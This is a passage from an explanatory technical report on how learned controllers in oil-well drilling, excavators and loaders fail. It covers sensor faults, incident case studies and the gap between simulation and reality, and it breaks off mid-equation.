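# Failure modes of learned controllers in autonomous drilling and heavy industrial machinery

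## How learned controllers are used on drill rigs and heavy machines

A controller turns measurements of a machine into commands for it, such as putting more weight on the drill bit, swinging the boom more slowly, or running one fewer generator. In a learned controller, the mapping from measurements to commands, called the policy, comes from fitting software to data or from trial and error rather than from engineers writing it by hand. Drilling contractors and construction firms now run learned software on rigs and excavators, and researchers test it on mining loaders. It almost always runs alongside conventional automation on the same machine, and suppliers often leave it unclear which part does what.

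A failure mode is a repeatable way of departing from intended behaviour, and it can occur without a broken component. In 2022, Patterson-UTI, a US drilling contractor, introduced rule-based software to switch off surplus generators on its rigs. According to Whitfield (2026), in *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls*, the software sometimes stopped a generator shortly before the load rose again, and the drillers had to wait for it to come back online. The rule used only recent power readings, so this failure could recur whenever a lull preceded a surge. Many drillers disabled or overrode the automatic shutdowns.

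### How a rig drills a well

A rotary rig hangs a string of steel pipe, often several kilometres long, from a hoist and turns it from the top with a motor. The bit sits at the lower end, beneath a heavy section that holds steering tools and sensors. The part of the string's weight that the hoist does not carry presses the bit into the rock, and this force is called the weight on bit. Weight on bit and rotation speed largely determine the rate of penetration (ROP), which is how fast the hole deepens, usually in metres per hour. Increasing weight or rotation speed does not always increase ROP. Some combinations cause stick-slip, a twisting oscillation in which the bit repeatedly stops and then spins fast, which wears out bits and tools. Many rigs have an autodriller, a conventional feedback controller that lets out the hoist line to hold a chosen weight or ROP. Much of the newer software changes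 the autodriller's set points.

Pumps push drilling fluid down the inside of the pipe, out through the bit and back up around the outside, where it carries the rock cuttings to the surface. The fluid also holds back whatever is in the rock. The pressure at the bottom of the well is approximately

bottomhole pressure = ρgh + friction pressure + choke pressure

where ρ is the density of the fluid, g the acceleration of gravity and h the vertical depth. For fluid of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre in a well 3,000 metres deep, the first term alone comes to about 44 megapascals, more than 400 times atmospheric pressure. The total has to stay inside the pressure window. Below the window, formation fluid flows into the well; this is a kick, and it can become a blowout. Above it, the rock fractures and drilling fluid drains away into the cracks.

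Every time the crew stops the pumps to add a length of pipe, the friction pressure drops to zero, which can cause a kick where the pressure window is narrow. In managed pressure drilling (MPD), a surface valve called the choke closes slightly to compensate, which raises the surface pressure. Pulling the pipe out of the hole and running it back in, called tripping, also disturbs the pressure because the pipe acts like a loose piston. Many wells end in a long horizontal section called the lateral, and keeping it inside the oil-bearing layer is called geosteering.

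### Machines that drill for blasting, dig, load and haul

Blast-hole drills work in surface mines and quarries, where they bore rows of comparatively short holes for explosives. They generally clear the cuttings with compressed air and do not have to keep the pressure in the hole within a set range. The difficulties are finding each hole's position, levelling the machine on its jacks and keeping the bit from jamming in broken rock.

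An excavator uses hydraulic cylinders to move its boom, stick and bucket, and its upper body swings above the tracks. A wheel loader drives its bucket into a pile, then lifts and curls it while the wheels keep pushing. The tyres spin if the loader pushes too hard, and the bucket comes up half empty if it pushes too little. Underground mines use a low-built version called a load-haul-dump machine. Haul trucks carry the rock to a crusher or dump site. They share roads with other vehicles, and road conditions change with the weather, so controlling them is more like driving a car than digging.

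### The control loop

The software on all these machines repeats one cycle. It takes measurements, estimates the state of the machine and its surroundings, chooses a command, and sends it to actuators, whose movement changes the next measurement. *From Target Selection to Digging* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaled-down hydraulic excavator in enough detail to trace the whole cycle. The excavator stayed in one place and dug one type of soil, and its software combines learned policies with fixed rules.

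A LiDAR (a laser scanner) surveys the pile, and a camera faces forward. Encoders measure how far each cylinder has extended, and an inertial sensor measures the heading of the upper body. A computer builds a height map with 10-centimetre cells from the scans, then uses hand-written rules to score possible digging spots on soil depth, confidence in the measurement, clearance from the edge, relative height and roughness. To keep noise in the scans from shifting the target, a new spot must beat the current one by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 and hold its place for three frames. The software also estimates the position of the bucket's teeth from the joint positions and the known shape of the arm. If the map or the geometry is wrong, the rest of the loop acts on incorrect information about the pile or the arm.

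A scheduler then decides which program controls the machine. One policy, trained for two million steps in a simulator, brings the empty bucket to the pile and carries the full one away. Another policy does the digging. The researchers trained it on 83 recorded episodes of human operators and checked it on 21 more. It takes in a camera image and 11 numbers describing the machine's position and motion, then outputs the next 20 joystick commands. The machine executes 10 of them before it takes a new image. A fixed routine empties the bucket. A microcontroller converts the commands into signals for the hydraulics and the swing motor. Hydraulic actuators have dead zones, ranges of small commands that produce little or no movement, and these differ between extending and retracting.

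The learned digging policy lifted an average of 6.52 kilograms per completed cycle, compared with 2.68 for a fixed digging routine. The machine also completed three runs of five scoops without human help. The fixed routine was a weak baseline because it moved the cylinders to the same preset positions whatever the pile looked like.

This loop can fail even when every part is working. Dust in front of a scanner can cause a false measurement. A policy that did well in the simulator may perform worse on a real machine whose valves respond more slowly, a difference between simulation and reality called the simulator gap. A policy trained on dry soil may encounter wet clay, which is an example of distribution shift, where inputs or dynamics differ from those in training. The objective, the formula used to score the policy in training, may omit something the crew cares about. Problems can also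 arise from the controller's interactions with other programs, people and vehicles. On Zhao and colleagues' machine, control passes between programs at every stage of the scoop, and on a building site people and trucks move into the space where the bucket swings.

On a drill rig, the same control loop spans kilometres. The rig usually estimates weight on bit from the load on the hoist, but friction along the hole makes the actual force at the bit different.

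### Rules, equations and learning

Rule-based control follows instructions that a person wrote, such as stopping a generator when demand falls below a threshold. An engineer can read these instructions and work out what the controller will do, including where it will go wrong.

Model-based control calculates its commands from equations for the machine or the well. JPT (2026), the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, summarises a system that uses a physics model of the drillstring, run on a computer at the rig, to estimate conditions at the bit, so that the rig can steer with little help from a remote centre. The structure of such models comes from mechanics, although data are also used, usually to calibrate a friction coefficient or a similar quantity. The models become inaccurate where their equations omit an important effect.

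Supervised learning fits a function to examples that come with the right answer. On heavy machines it is used for imitation, as in the digging policy above, and for prediction. JPT's *Machine-Learning Model Developed for Rate-of-Penetration Optimization* presents a model that estimates rate of penetration (ROP) and a separate optimiser that queries it as a black box. The model issues no commands, but its errors still affect drilling because the optimiser picks the settings with the highest predicted ROP, which the model may have overestimated. The wheel-loader system in *Optimizing wheel loader performance* (2025) also uses learning only for prediction. A conventional force-responsive controller fills the bucket of a Komatsu WA320-7, while neural networks fitted to more than 10,000 loading actions predict the load and the resulting shape of the pile. A search program uses these predictions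 to plan where to dig. In gravel, the networks were about 95% accurate on loading performance and 97% on the resulting pile.

Reinforcement learning needs no right answers. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, define it as learning by trial and error to maximise accumulated return, which a reward function expresses as a single number for each state and action. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

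r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Tang and colleagues also explain the reliance on simulators. Collecting the trials on a physical robot is often inefficient or unsafe, but an exact replica of the real world is usually impossible to build.

Designers choose how much control to give the learned policy. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a policy on a Hitachi ZX120 excavator outputs four numbers, which a conventional program turns into a path for the bucket, so a poor output misplaces a scoop. Zhao and colleagues' motion policy instead sends speed references to the actuators at each step, so a poor output can disturb the motion at any moment.

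Controllers can also be trained on records instead of in a simulator. To replace its generator rules, Patterson-UTI took two months of data from each of 104 land rigs and trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The state covers power demand, generator status and what the rig is doing, and the action is to add a generator, remove one or leave the number alone. The software recommends the action with the highest estimate. During training, it estimated how the feasible changes in each recorded situation would have affected fuel efficiency, stability and reserve power. Training on records suits this problem because the number of running generators has little effect on how much power the crew will want next. The method is less suited to choosing weight on bit, because a different weight would have changed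 every later reading in the record.

### Advisory mode and closed loop

Patterson-UTI's network works in advisory mode, in which software makes recommendations and a person accepts or rejects them. Each recommendation appears as a pop-up on the driller's screen. In closed-loop operation, the software sends commands to the machine without a person approving each one. The oilfield service company SLB sells its DrillOps software in both forms, and SLB's *Let AI driven workflows execute autonomous operations* makes the same distinction.

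Patterson-UTI tried the network in 2023 and 2024 on nine rigs with especially variable loads, all of which had used the rules before. Generator shutdowns fell by a median of 2.3 a day and the number of ignored recommendations by 5.9 a day, while the average number of generators running rose by only 0.04. The company attributes the change to better timing, and the steady generator count supports that. The fall in ignored recommendations is weaker evidence, because the network issued fewer alerts, so there were fewer to ignore. The trial does not establish a fuel saving, and Whitfield lists long-term fuel use among the things the company still plans to quantify.

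A system that only advises drillers is useful only if they read its advice, and safer only if they evaluate it before acting. William Fox of the software firm Corva told E&P that drillers often underused his company's drilling tool when it could only advise, because they had other things to attend to. Corva and the contractor Nabors therefore connected it to the rig, creating a commercial closed-loop control system with a learned component. Whitfield (2026) reports in *Nabors, Corva advance digital partnership with integration of edge computing and AI* that machine-learning models analyse drilling data and produce set points between minimum and maximum thresholds, which Nabors' rig operating system executes automatically. On rigs without that operating system, the companies' joint platform can only advise, and some customers prefer this because they are not ready to let software control the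 pumps and hoist.

*H&P set to launch ROP optimizer combining machine learning with physics-based modeling* (Whitfield, 2026) describes a system from H&P, another US contractor. According to the article, a learned model predicts ROP from data on nearby wells and the well in progress, while a physics model rules out rotation speeds that would cause vibration. The system sends new set points to the autodriller at regular depth intervals. The driller approves this arrangement and can take over at any point, but does not have to confirm each change. The system is therefore closed loop in the sense used here, though it is close to the boundary.

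H&P says that on a 7,000-foot (about 2,100-metre) lateral in South Texas, the software governed 97% of the drilling and average ROP was 26% higher than in two neighbouring wells. It also says the driller followed every recommendation, but the autodriller carried them out automatically, so this mostly means that the driller didn't override them. Two wells are a very small comparison group, although they shared the formation and the bottomhole assembly design. H&P planned a commercial launch for later in 2026.

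### Automated wells in the North Sea, Guyana and Brazil

Learning is better documented on wells with less extensive closed-loop automation. Halliburton (2025) announced in February that it and Sekal, a Norwegian drilling-software company, had delivered a well for the oil company Equinor on the Norwegian continental shelf with "the world's first automated on-bottom drilling system". "On-bottom" means while the bit is cutting rock. Halliburton's LOGIX software handled steering and coordination, Sekal's DrillTronics supplied hydraulic limits and automatic functions, and both worked through the rig's own control system. Halliburton credits real-time models of the subsurface, the fluid and the pressure, but names no learned component and gives no performance figures for the well.

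A second project, offshore Guyana with ExxonMobil, added automated geosteering. A resistivity tool senses the rock around the well, and software estimates the rock layers from its signal. The system then steers within the reservoir while also controlling drilling and tripping. Halliburton (2026) says that the reservoir section finished about 15% ahead of plan, that tripping took about 33% less time, and that the system placed about 470 metres of the lateral in the reservoir. The first figure depends on how cautious the plan was, and the company gives no baseline for the second. JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana* describes DrillTronics, the known core of the system, as a physics-based model. It is unknown whether the steering or coordinating software contains anything learned.

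Halliburton bought Sekal in April 2026. Sekal's software has contributed to more than 1,300 wells, according to the announcement as reported in JPT's *Halliburton Acquires Sekal To Expand Drilling Automation Portfolio*. That figure covers all of Sekal's products, so it doesn't measure how many wells were under closed-loop control.

SLB claimed autonomous on-bottom drilling more than a year before Halliburton's claimed first. In January 2024, SLB (2024) reported that its software had drilled 99% of a 2.6-kilometre section in autonomous mode at Equinor's Peregrino C platform off Brazil, and that ROP had risen by 60% over a five-well programme. SLB does not give the baseline for the 60% or explain why the remaining 26 metres or so were not drilled in autonomous mode. According to JPT's *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor*, DrillPilot ran pipe handling and equipment,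 DrillOps ran the drilling itself, and Neuro designed and adjusted the well path.

SLB calls DrillOps "AI-driven" but does not say whether its planner was fitted to data or follows hand-written logic. SLB's *Redefining drilling performance* (2025) describes an AI planner that sets priorities among specialised engineering models, and elsewhere the company calls its ROP optimisation model-based. Its six-level autonomy scale ranks systems by how independently they work, not by how they were built. *Redefining drilling performance* also promotes adjustments "closer to technical limits" than a conservative advance plan would allow. Working closer to those limits leaves less room for error in the planner's models, whether or not the planner itself is learned.

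### Excavators and loaders in 2026

Claims of learned control are more direct in construction. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, put excavators with no operator aboard to work in Texas and Nevada in August 2026, after a year of tests under human supervision. According to the company, a site manager sets the plan, then an end-to-end machine-learning model trained over tens of thousands of hours in the field perceives the site, plans the motion and carries it out (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, earlier told The Robot Report that the system learns to emulate the best operators, which suggests imitation learning, though the company has not ruled out other training methods.

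The machines signal for help when they get stuck. Sofman told Construction Dive that they run autonomously only in approved conditions and stop if the system detects a fault. The company says they also stop when a person or object comes too close. These accounts do not specify whether the stop for a nearby person depends on the same learned model that drives the digging or on a separate safety filter, which is software that blocks a command when it would break a stated limit. Neither report gives a productivity or accident figure from the sites.

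Gravis Robotics, a Zurich company, trains its models largely on simulated earth and fits its kit to excavators from many manufacturers. Its product ranges from guidance for an operator in the cab to full autonomy, in which one person supervises several machines. Nolan (2025), in *Gravis Robotics raises $23M to tackle construction's labor shortage with AI-powered machines*, reported that the company was not aiming for fully unmanned sites and that its machines were in use in seven countries. That count does not show how many of the machines dig autonomously and how many only guide an operator. *Gravis Robotics raises $200M for autonomous construction* (The Robot Report, 2026) reports the company's claim of up to 30% more productivity than peak manual operation, but gives no details of the comparison.

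There is less public evidence of learned controllers on loaders. *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a learned controller for loading blasted rock in underground mines, but this is still research. In March 2026, Liebherr's *Wheel loaders in focus* (2026) still described the company's autonomous wheel loader as a prototype and did not specify its design. Volvo CE offers automatic bucket filling on its loaders but does not say whether any of it is learned.

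## Faulty, delayed and missing sensor readings

A controller acts on sensor readings, which may not match the actual state of the well or machine. If a gauge overstates the pressure in a well, software that lowers high pressure can work as designed and still leave the well with too little. Hand-written and learned controllers share this weakness, but they differ in how easily an engineer can predict their response to a bad reading.

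The usual sensor faults are bias, drift, drop-out, noise and delay, and some are much easier to notice than others. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, distinguishes failures that equipment detects through self-testing or monitoring from hidden failures, which people find during a test, by chance, or when they need the equipment and it does not work. A dead cable is usually easy to notice, but a gauge that reads 20 bar too high can go unnoticed because its readings look normal.

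### Bias: a worked example

Bias is a constant error in a reading. Its effect is easiest to follow in MPD, where the controller adjusts the choke to hold a set pressure there. The numbers below are illustrative. In the 3,000-metre well used as an example earlier, the weight of the fluid alone contributes about 441 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure). If friction adds 15 bar and the choke adds 20, the formula for bottomhole pressure gives

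bottomhole pressure = 441 + 15 + 20 = 476 bar

Suppose that formation fluid enters the well when the pressure at the bottom falls below 460 bar, which leaves a margin of 16 bar. The choke sensor develops a bias of 20 bar, so it reads 40 bar when the true pressure is 20 bar. The controller opens the choke until the reading returns to 20 bar, by which time the true pressure is zero. The pressure at the bottom is then 441 + 15 + 0 = 456 bar, and the well takes a kick.

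The controller's display shows no error at all. A feedback controller that keeps adjusting until its reading matches the set point settles at

true pressure = set point − bias

so the whole bias ends up in the well, and an alarm on the gap between reading and set point stays silent. A sensor that read 20 bar too low would do the opposite. The controller would close the choke until the true pressure there was 40 bar, which would put 496 bar at the bottom and might fracture the rock. Stopping the pumps to add pipe doesn't help either. Friction falls to zero, the set point rises to 35 bar to compensate, the biased sensor leaves 15 bar at the choke, and the total is 456 bar again.

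### The Mærsk Gallant kick

*Automatisering og autonome systemer* (Johnsen, Holen et al., 2020), a SINTEF study, reviews the investigation of a sensor-related incident on the drilling rig Mærsk Gallant. The crew was using managed pressure drilling (MPD) equipment for dynamic pore-pressure tests, which lower the pressure in the well to find the point at which formation fluid starts to flow in. The pressure sensor just upstream of the choke, PT4, began to read too high. The automatic valve opened too far, the pressure in the well fell, and about 12 cubic metres of formation fluid entered. These tests deliberately bring the well close to the lower edge of its pressure window, so there would have been little margin for sensor error.

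The driller saw the pressure near the bit and the pump pressure fall together, noticed unusual torque, and closed a valve in the blowout preventer, the stack of large valves that can seal a well. That valve leaked. The crew on the drill floor then decided to keep the valves shut on the device that seals the top of the well around the pipe, but the device's operator did not get the message and opened one by hand. Fluid overflowed into the trip tanks, which measure small changes in volume. The crew noticed the overflow but did not understand it. Several more valves opened and closed before the driller regained control by closing the annular preventer, a valve that seals around the pipe.

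Neither SINTEF study describes the choke controller as learned. A conventional controller that relied on PT4 would also have opened the valve, so the incident is best treated as evidence about automatic pressure control in general.

The root causes identified by the investigation included a cable to PT4 that the crew had not installed robustly enough, weak alarm functions for the pressure sensors, poor planning and inadequate communication. Johnsen and colleagues also point to three sensors, apparently all within the MPD equipment, whose readings were inconsistent with each other but did not set off an alarm. They take this as a sign that the system needed a more robust algorithm. The bad reading explains why the valve moved, and the leaking preventer and the lost message help explain why the recovery took so many steps.

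### Deepsea Bollsta: calibration and human judgement

Calibration, which ties an instrument's output to known conditions, can also introduce bias. On 23 September 2025, the rig Deepsea Bollsta was permanently plugging a well for Equinor on the Troll field in the North Sea. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator that commissioned both SINTEF studies under its former name, investigated what happened next.

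A few days earlier, a contractor had lowered a logging tool into the well to check the cement behind a steel casing, assess corrosion and look for gas behind the steel. People interpreted the log as showing adequate cement and no free gas, so they planned to cut the casing 160 metres below the seabed with the annular preventer open. The cutting blades started at about 03:50, and roughly eight minutes later the crew felt a movement that they took for a successful cut. They expected a slight backflow because the fluid behind the casing was heavier than the fluid in the well. Instead, water and gas rushed up through the drill floor and into the room where vibrating screens clean the drilling fluid.

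Equinor estimates that about 930 kilograms of gas escaped, according to Havtil. One of the 114 people on board suffered minor injuries, and the crew shut the well in soon after seeing the flow. Havtil believes the gas could have ignited under slightly different circumstances. JPT's *Equinor Releases Findings on 'Red 1' Well Control Event at Troll Field* reports that Equinor's own investigation also cites calibration issues and that the company gave the event its highest severity rating.

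In this case, faulty calibration misled people rather than a controller, and it was one of several causes. The direct cause was the failure of the well's outer barrier, which had let gas collect behind the casing. Havtil also found that the logging technology was not qualified for identifying gas, so even a perfectly calibrated tool might have missed it. The case is relevant to automation because software that relied on the same log to the same degree would have had no better basis for closing the preventer before the cut.

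### Drift and drop-out

Drift is an error that grows slowly. If the choke sensor in the worked example drifted upward by half a bar an hour, the error would use up the 16-bar margin in 32 hours. No single reading would differ noticeably from the one before, so an alarm for sudden jumps would miss it. On an excavator, drift in the upper body's heading sensor shifts the software's estimate of the bucket's position sideways. At a reach of eight metres, one degree of error shifts the estimate by 14 centimetres, more than the width of a cell in the height map used by Zhao and colleagues' excavator.

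In a drop-out, readings stop arriving, and the result depends on what the software puts in their place. Many systems keep the last good value for a while. Suppose the choke reading in the example freezes at 20 bar just as the crew slows the pumps to add pipe. The set point rises towards 35, the reading stays at 20, and the controller keeps closing the choke while fluid is still flowing through it. The true pressure may overshoot without any change in the frozen reading. If the software substituted zero instead, the controller would close the choke even faster.

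Ottermo and colleagues held nine group interviews with 37 people from oil companies, drilling companies and suppliers. Participants described deviations that included lost communication with a mud pump, communication failures in the software that controls automated systems, and crews overriding anti-collision systems because a sensor had failed or dropped out. After such an override, machines that handle heavy pipe can keep moving without collision protection. The interviews do not establish how often any of these deviations occurred or whether any of the systems used learned components.

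A working sensor can also miss an obstacle. Johnsen and colleagues describe driverless carts that have moved goods around St. Olavs hospital in Trondheim since 2008 or 2009. Their sensors could miss a forklift because the space under its raised forks looked empty, so the hospital hung skirts on the forklifts to make them detectable. The carts had no known accidents up to 2020, but they ran mostly in their own basement. An excavator on an open site isn't separated from people and trucks in this way, and it is hardly practical to attach a marker to every object that might enter its path.

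### Noise and delay

Noise is random variation from one reading to the next, and it does the most damage where software subtracts one reading from another. Suppose a rig calculates ROP from the height of its hoist, and each height reading may be off by one centimetre. The difference between two readings could then be off by two centimetres. If the readings are a second apart, that means an error of up to 72 metres per hour, which is more than the true ROP in many formations. If they are a minute apart, the error is at most 1.2 metres per hour. Averaging over a minute removes most of the noise, but a sudden change in the rock shows up late because the result describes the past minute. Zhao and colleagues accepted a similar delay when they made their excavator wait three frames before it moved to a new digging spot.

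A delayed reading may be perfectly accurate and still lead to the wrong command. Take a controller that changes the choke pressure at each step by the full error it reads. With fresh readings, a 10-bar error disappears in one step. If every reading is one step old, the controller corrects an error that it has already removed, and the error runs

10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, …

without ever dying out. With readings two steps old, the swings grow. Correcting only a quarter of the error at each step cures the one-step case, where the sequence becomes 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1 and so on, but the controller then takes longer to deal with a real loss of pressure. A valve that responds slowly adds further delay after the command has gone out.

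Delayed and missing readings are a bigger problem in drilling than in digging because the most useful sensors are at the far end of the pipe. According to Ottermo and colleagues, data from these sensors usually reach the surface as acoustic or electromagnetic signals, or through wired pipe, which has a built-in cable. Johnsen and colleagues, citing earlier work, list the delay between downhole tools and the models that use their data among the hardest problems in automated drilling. A low data rate adds to the delay. If a link carried 10 bits a second and had to send twenty 10-bit measurements in turn, each measurement would update only once every 20 seconds. Tools that signal through pressure pulses in flowing drilling fluid also stop transmitting when the pumps stop, which is when an MPD controller has the most to do.

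Wired pipe solves much of this but costs considerably more. It also conflicts with automation. Ottermo and colleagues report that handling wired pipe requires people on the drill floor, but the automated drilling control system their interviewees described is allowed to run only when nobody is there. Some rigs have used both at once as a deviation from normal procedure, after a separate risk analysis of the job.

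### Judging the bottom of the well from the surface

When downhole data are slow or absent, software infers conditions at the bit from surface measurements. This inference can be wrong even when the surface sensor is accurate. If the load on the hoist falls by 100 kilonewtons as the bit touches bottom, a simple calculation attributes all 100 to weight on the bit. But if friction along a horizontal section carries 40 of them, the bit receives only 60, and a controller that holds the calculated weight at 100 drills with too little weight. When the friction suddenly releases, the weight on the bit rises without a command from the controller.

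Rotation presents a similar problem. Ottermo and colleagues compare the drill string to a long torsion spring. During stick-slip, the motor at the top can turn at a steady speed while the bit does not. A policy that receives only the speed at the top may have an accurate reading, but it lacks the bit's speed. Torque at the surface gives some indication of the twisting, although friction along the string also affects the torque.

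People type some inputs into the software by hand, including settings and the properties of drilling fluid, which crews still commonly measure by taking samples. If someone entered a density of 1,550 instead of 1,500 in the worked example, the calculated bottomhole pressure would be about 15 bar too high, which is nearly the whole margin. Interviewees told Ottermo and colleagues that companies rarely or never report mistakes with decimal points, units and typed values, so the absence of these errors from incident records is weak evidence that they are rare.

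### What learning adds

A hand-written controller states which reading it uses and how. In a learned policy, this depends on what the training data rewarded, and the data may not settle the matter. Suppose two signals x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training and the policy needs their common value. The formula

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

fits perfectly for any weights that add up to one. Now x₁ develops a bias of 20 bar. The estimate is off by 20 if w₁ is 1, by 10 if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is zero. Training scored all three versions the same. A real policy has many thousands of weights instead of two, but the difficulty carries over: good performance with healthy sensors does not reveal which sensor the policy depends on. Engineers can find out by falsifying one input at a time and watching the commands.

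A policy also has no explicit model of sensor failure unless its designers provide one. A basic feedback controller has none either, but an engineer who adds a plausibility check to it can usually work out what happens when the check replaces a reading with an estimate. This is harder with a neural network, because the replacement creates another unfamiliar combination of inputs. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs may also miss a biased sensor, because the reading in the worked example returns to 20 bar, the value the policy saw most often.

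Correcting a miscalibrated gauge can cause errors in a policy trained on rig records. If the gauge always read 10 bar too high while the data were being collected, the policy may have learned to allow for it. After a technician corrects the gauge, that policy would act as if the pressure were 10 bar lower than it is. If engineers keep calibration records with the training data, they can correct the old readings and retrain the policy.

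*Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Managed Pressure Drilling* (2020) tests a learned controller that adjusts the choke to hold downhole pressure while the crew adds pipe. The researchers trained the agent with deep Q-learning, the family of methods behind Patterson-UTI's generator software, on data with step changes in the pressure set point and changing flows of drilling fluid at various well depths. They then ran it on pipe connections in a simplified numerical model of the well's hydraulics. The agent followed the set point at depths near the lower and upper bounds of the training data and stayed within its command limits.

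The study is evidence that a learned policy can cope with changing flow and depth within the range it was trained on. However, it was done in simulation, and tracking a set point does not show what the agent would do if the pressure signal were biased, frozen or late. The study presents not needing a complex dynamic model as an advantage. This saves engineering work, but such a model is also one of the better tools for detecting a failed sensor. Operators who train a choke controller this way would still have reason to run a hydraulic model alongside it.

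Learning can also help with bad readings. A policy that receives pump pressure, flow and torque as well as choke pressure has enough information to recognise the pattern that the driller on Mærsk Gallant noticed, but whether it does depends on whether recognising such patterns was useful during training. Ottermo and colleagues point out that users often struggle to follow everything that drilling models calculate, particularly as more of those models are built from empirical data and artificial intelligence instead of physics. They still think it important that users understand the process well enough to step in. A driller who did not know which readings to compare would have had little chance of recognising the fault in PT4.

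### Redundant sensors and physical cross-checks

The simplest protection is a second sensor. If two gauges disagree, something is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which gauge is at fault. With three gauges, the software can use the middle value. If the true pressure is about 20 bar and the gauges read 20, 21 and 40 bar, the middle value is 21, whereas the average is 27 because it includes about a third of the faulty gauge's error.

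Comparing redundant gauges works only if they fail independently. Three sensors that share a cable can drop out together, and three that a technician calibrated with the same faulty procedure will give the same wrong reading. The software also has to compare the readings. The investigation of Mærsk Gallant mentioned missing redundancy, but three sensors disagreed without triggering an alarm, which suggests that useful information went unused.

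A cross-check against physics compares different quantities, so it is less exposed to shared faults. In the worked example, the choke sensor reads 20 bar after the controller has opened the valve, and the formula predicts 476 bar at the bottom. A gauge near the bit would read 456 bar. The 20-bar mismatch reveals the fault, although an error in the fluid density or friction estimate could also cause it. Comparing flow into and out of the well gives another check, which doesn't depend on the pressure sensor. More fluid coming out than the pumps put in points to a kick, unless the excess comes from a temporary effect such as heating or compression.

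Setting the threshold for such an alarm is harder than calculating the mismatch. An error of 10 kilograms per cubic metre in density shifts the predicted pressure by about 3 bar, and Johnsen and colleagues stress that changing conditions during drilling make even detailed models inaccurate. A tight threshold would therefore trigger many false alarms. At the Pryor Trust well in the United States, drillers on both shifts had switched off an alarm system that gave many false alarms and was poorly suited to the different stages of the work. The system might have warned them that gas was flowing into the well before the blowout. Johnsen and colleagues' account mentions no learned controller at the well, but operators would be similarly tempted to switch off a cross-check on a learned controller if it gave many false alarms. A wide threshold would avoid this problem but miss smaller biases.

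Johnsen and colleagues note that the companies providing directional drilling, fluid handling and MPD often store their own data, which makes shared quality control difficult. Comparing choke pressure with pump flow and a gauge near the bit may require readings from three suppliers. If the suppliers' clocks disagree, a mismatch may mean only that the readings were taken at different times.

### Training with simulated faults

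Designers can also corrupt the readings during training. At the start of each simulated run, the software picks a fault, such as a bias of up to 20 bar on the choke sensor, a frozen flow reading or a delay of several steps. It then scores the policy on the true simulated pressure. A policy that receives only the latest readings cannot tell a recent change from a long-standing one, so it also needs a short history of readings and commands. Over many runs, it can learn to give less weight to a signal that no longer responds to the valve.

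Training the policy on corrupted sensor readings is cheaper than adding hardware and can cover combinations of faults that would be too risky to test on a live well. However, it prepares the policy mainly for faults the designers thought of, and heavy corruption can make the policy slow to respond when all the sensors are healthy. The 2020 managed-pressure study does not show how large either effect would be on a rig.

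Training also cannot supply missing information. A true pressure of 20 bar with a bias of 20 bar and a true pressure of 40 bar with no bias both produce a reading of 40 bar. A policy with no other evidence must give the same command in both cases, so it can do no better than aim for the middle of the pressure window. If the bias can be as large as B in either direction, the bottomhole pressure can end up anywhere from B below the target to B above it, so the window must be at least 2B wide. In a 15-bar window, a policy that relies on one pressure sensor can therefore tolerate at most 7.5 bar of undetected bias.

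## Differences between the training simulator and the real machine

Training with simulated sensor faults helps only if the rest of the simulator behaves like the machine. Every simulator leaves something out, and a policy can come to depend on the omission and then fail on a real machine even when every sensor works. The systems in this section are learned unless the text says otherwise, although several pass their commands to conventional controllers that operate the valves.

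Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than a real machine can make. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025) trained a policy for 15 million steps, with at most 500 steps per attempt, so the policy tried to pick up a rock at least 30,000 times. This took about 17 hours in simulation on a single workstation. On a real excavator, someone would have to put the rock back after each attempt, and an untrained policy moves the bucket almost at random. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) used about eight years of simulated experience.

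The simulator has to run much faster than real time, which limits its detail. Soil takes especially long to simulate. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* models it as thousands of colliding particles. Each practice scoop in the training stage with buried obstacles took about 20 times as much computing time as one in the stage without soil. A formula for digging resistance needs much less computing time, but it cannot represent soil collapsing around a buried object.

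### What simulators leave out

Many simulators treat a machine as rigid parts connected by joints. According to *Learning a System-Level Surrogate for Hydraulic Excavators* (2026), these simulators can model the rigid parts accurately but typically miss hydraulic effects, delays and real-world disturbances. On a real excavator, a valve takes time to open, the oil takes time to transmit pressure, and small commands may fall in a dead zone.

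Molaei and colleagues describe an earlier policy that other researchers had trained in simulation to dig out rigid objects. It often failed on a real Franka Panda robot arm because the simulator had left out soil forces. The Panda is a laboratory arm much weaker than an excavator, so this failure rate is weak evidence of how often full-sized machines would fail. The same omission could still affect them, because a policy trained without soil resistance has no opportunity to learn what to do when the bucket stalls.

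Differences in friction and wear are harder to notice. Simulated pumps do not normally wear, but on a real machine a worn pump or leaking seal makes a cylinder move more slowly for the same command. Cold oil can also slow it. If a quantity never varies in training, the policy can learn to rely on that fixed value without measuring it.

A simulator can omit some details of the real machine with little harm. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) studied a heavy vehicle whose hydraulic suspension adjusts to rough ground. A detailed tyre model did not seem necessary for this task, although the researchers warned that the simplified tyres might matter more on natural terrain. They concluded that transfer to the real vehicle did require an accurate actuator model, simulated delays and some way to stop the policy from switching between extreme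 commands. Apart from the actuator model, including delays in training had the most prominent effect on transfer.

### Delay: a worked example

The previous section showed how late readings can make a controller overcorrect. Late movement has the same effect. Take a conventional proportional controller, which commands a speed in proportion to the remaining distance e:

speed = K × e

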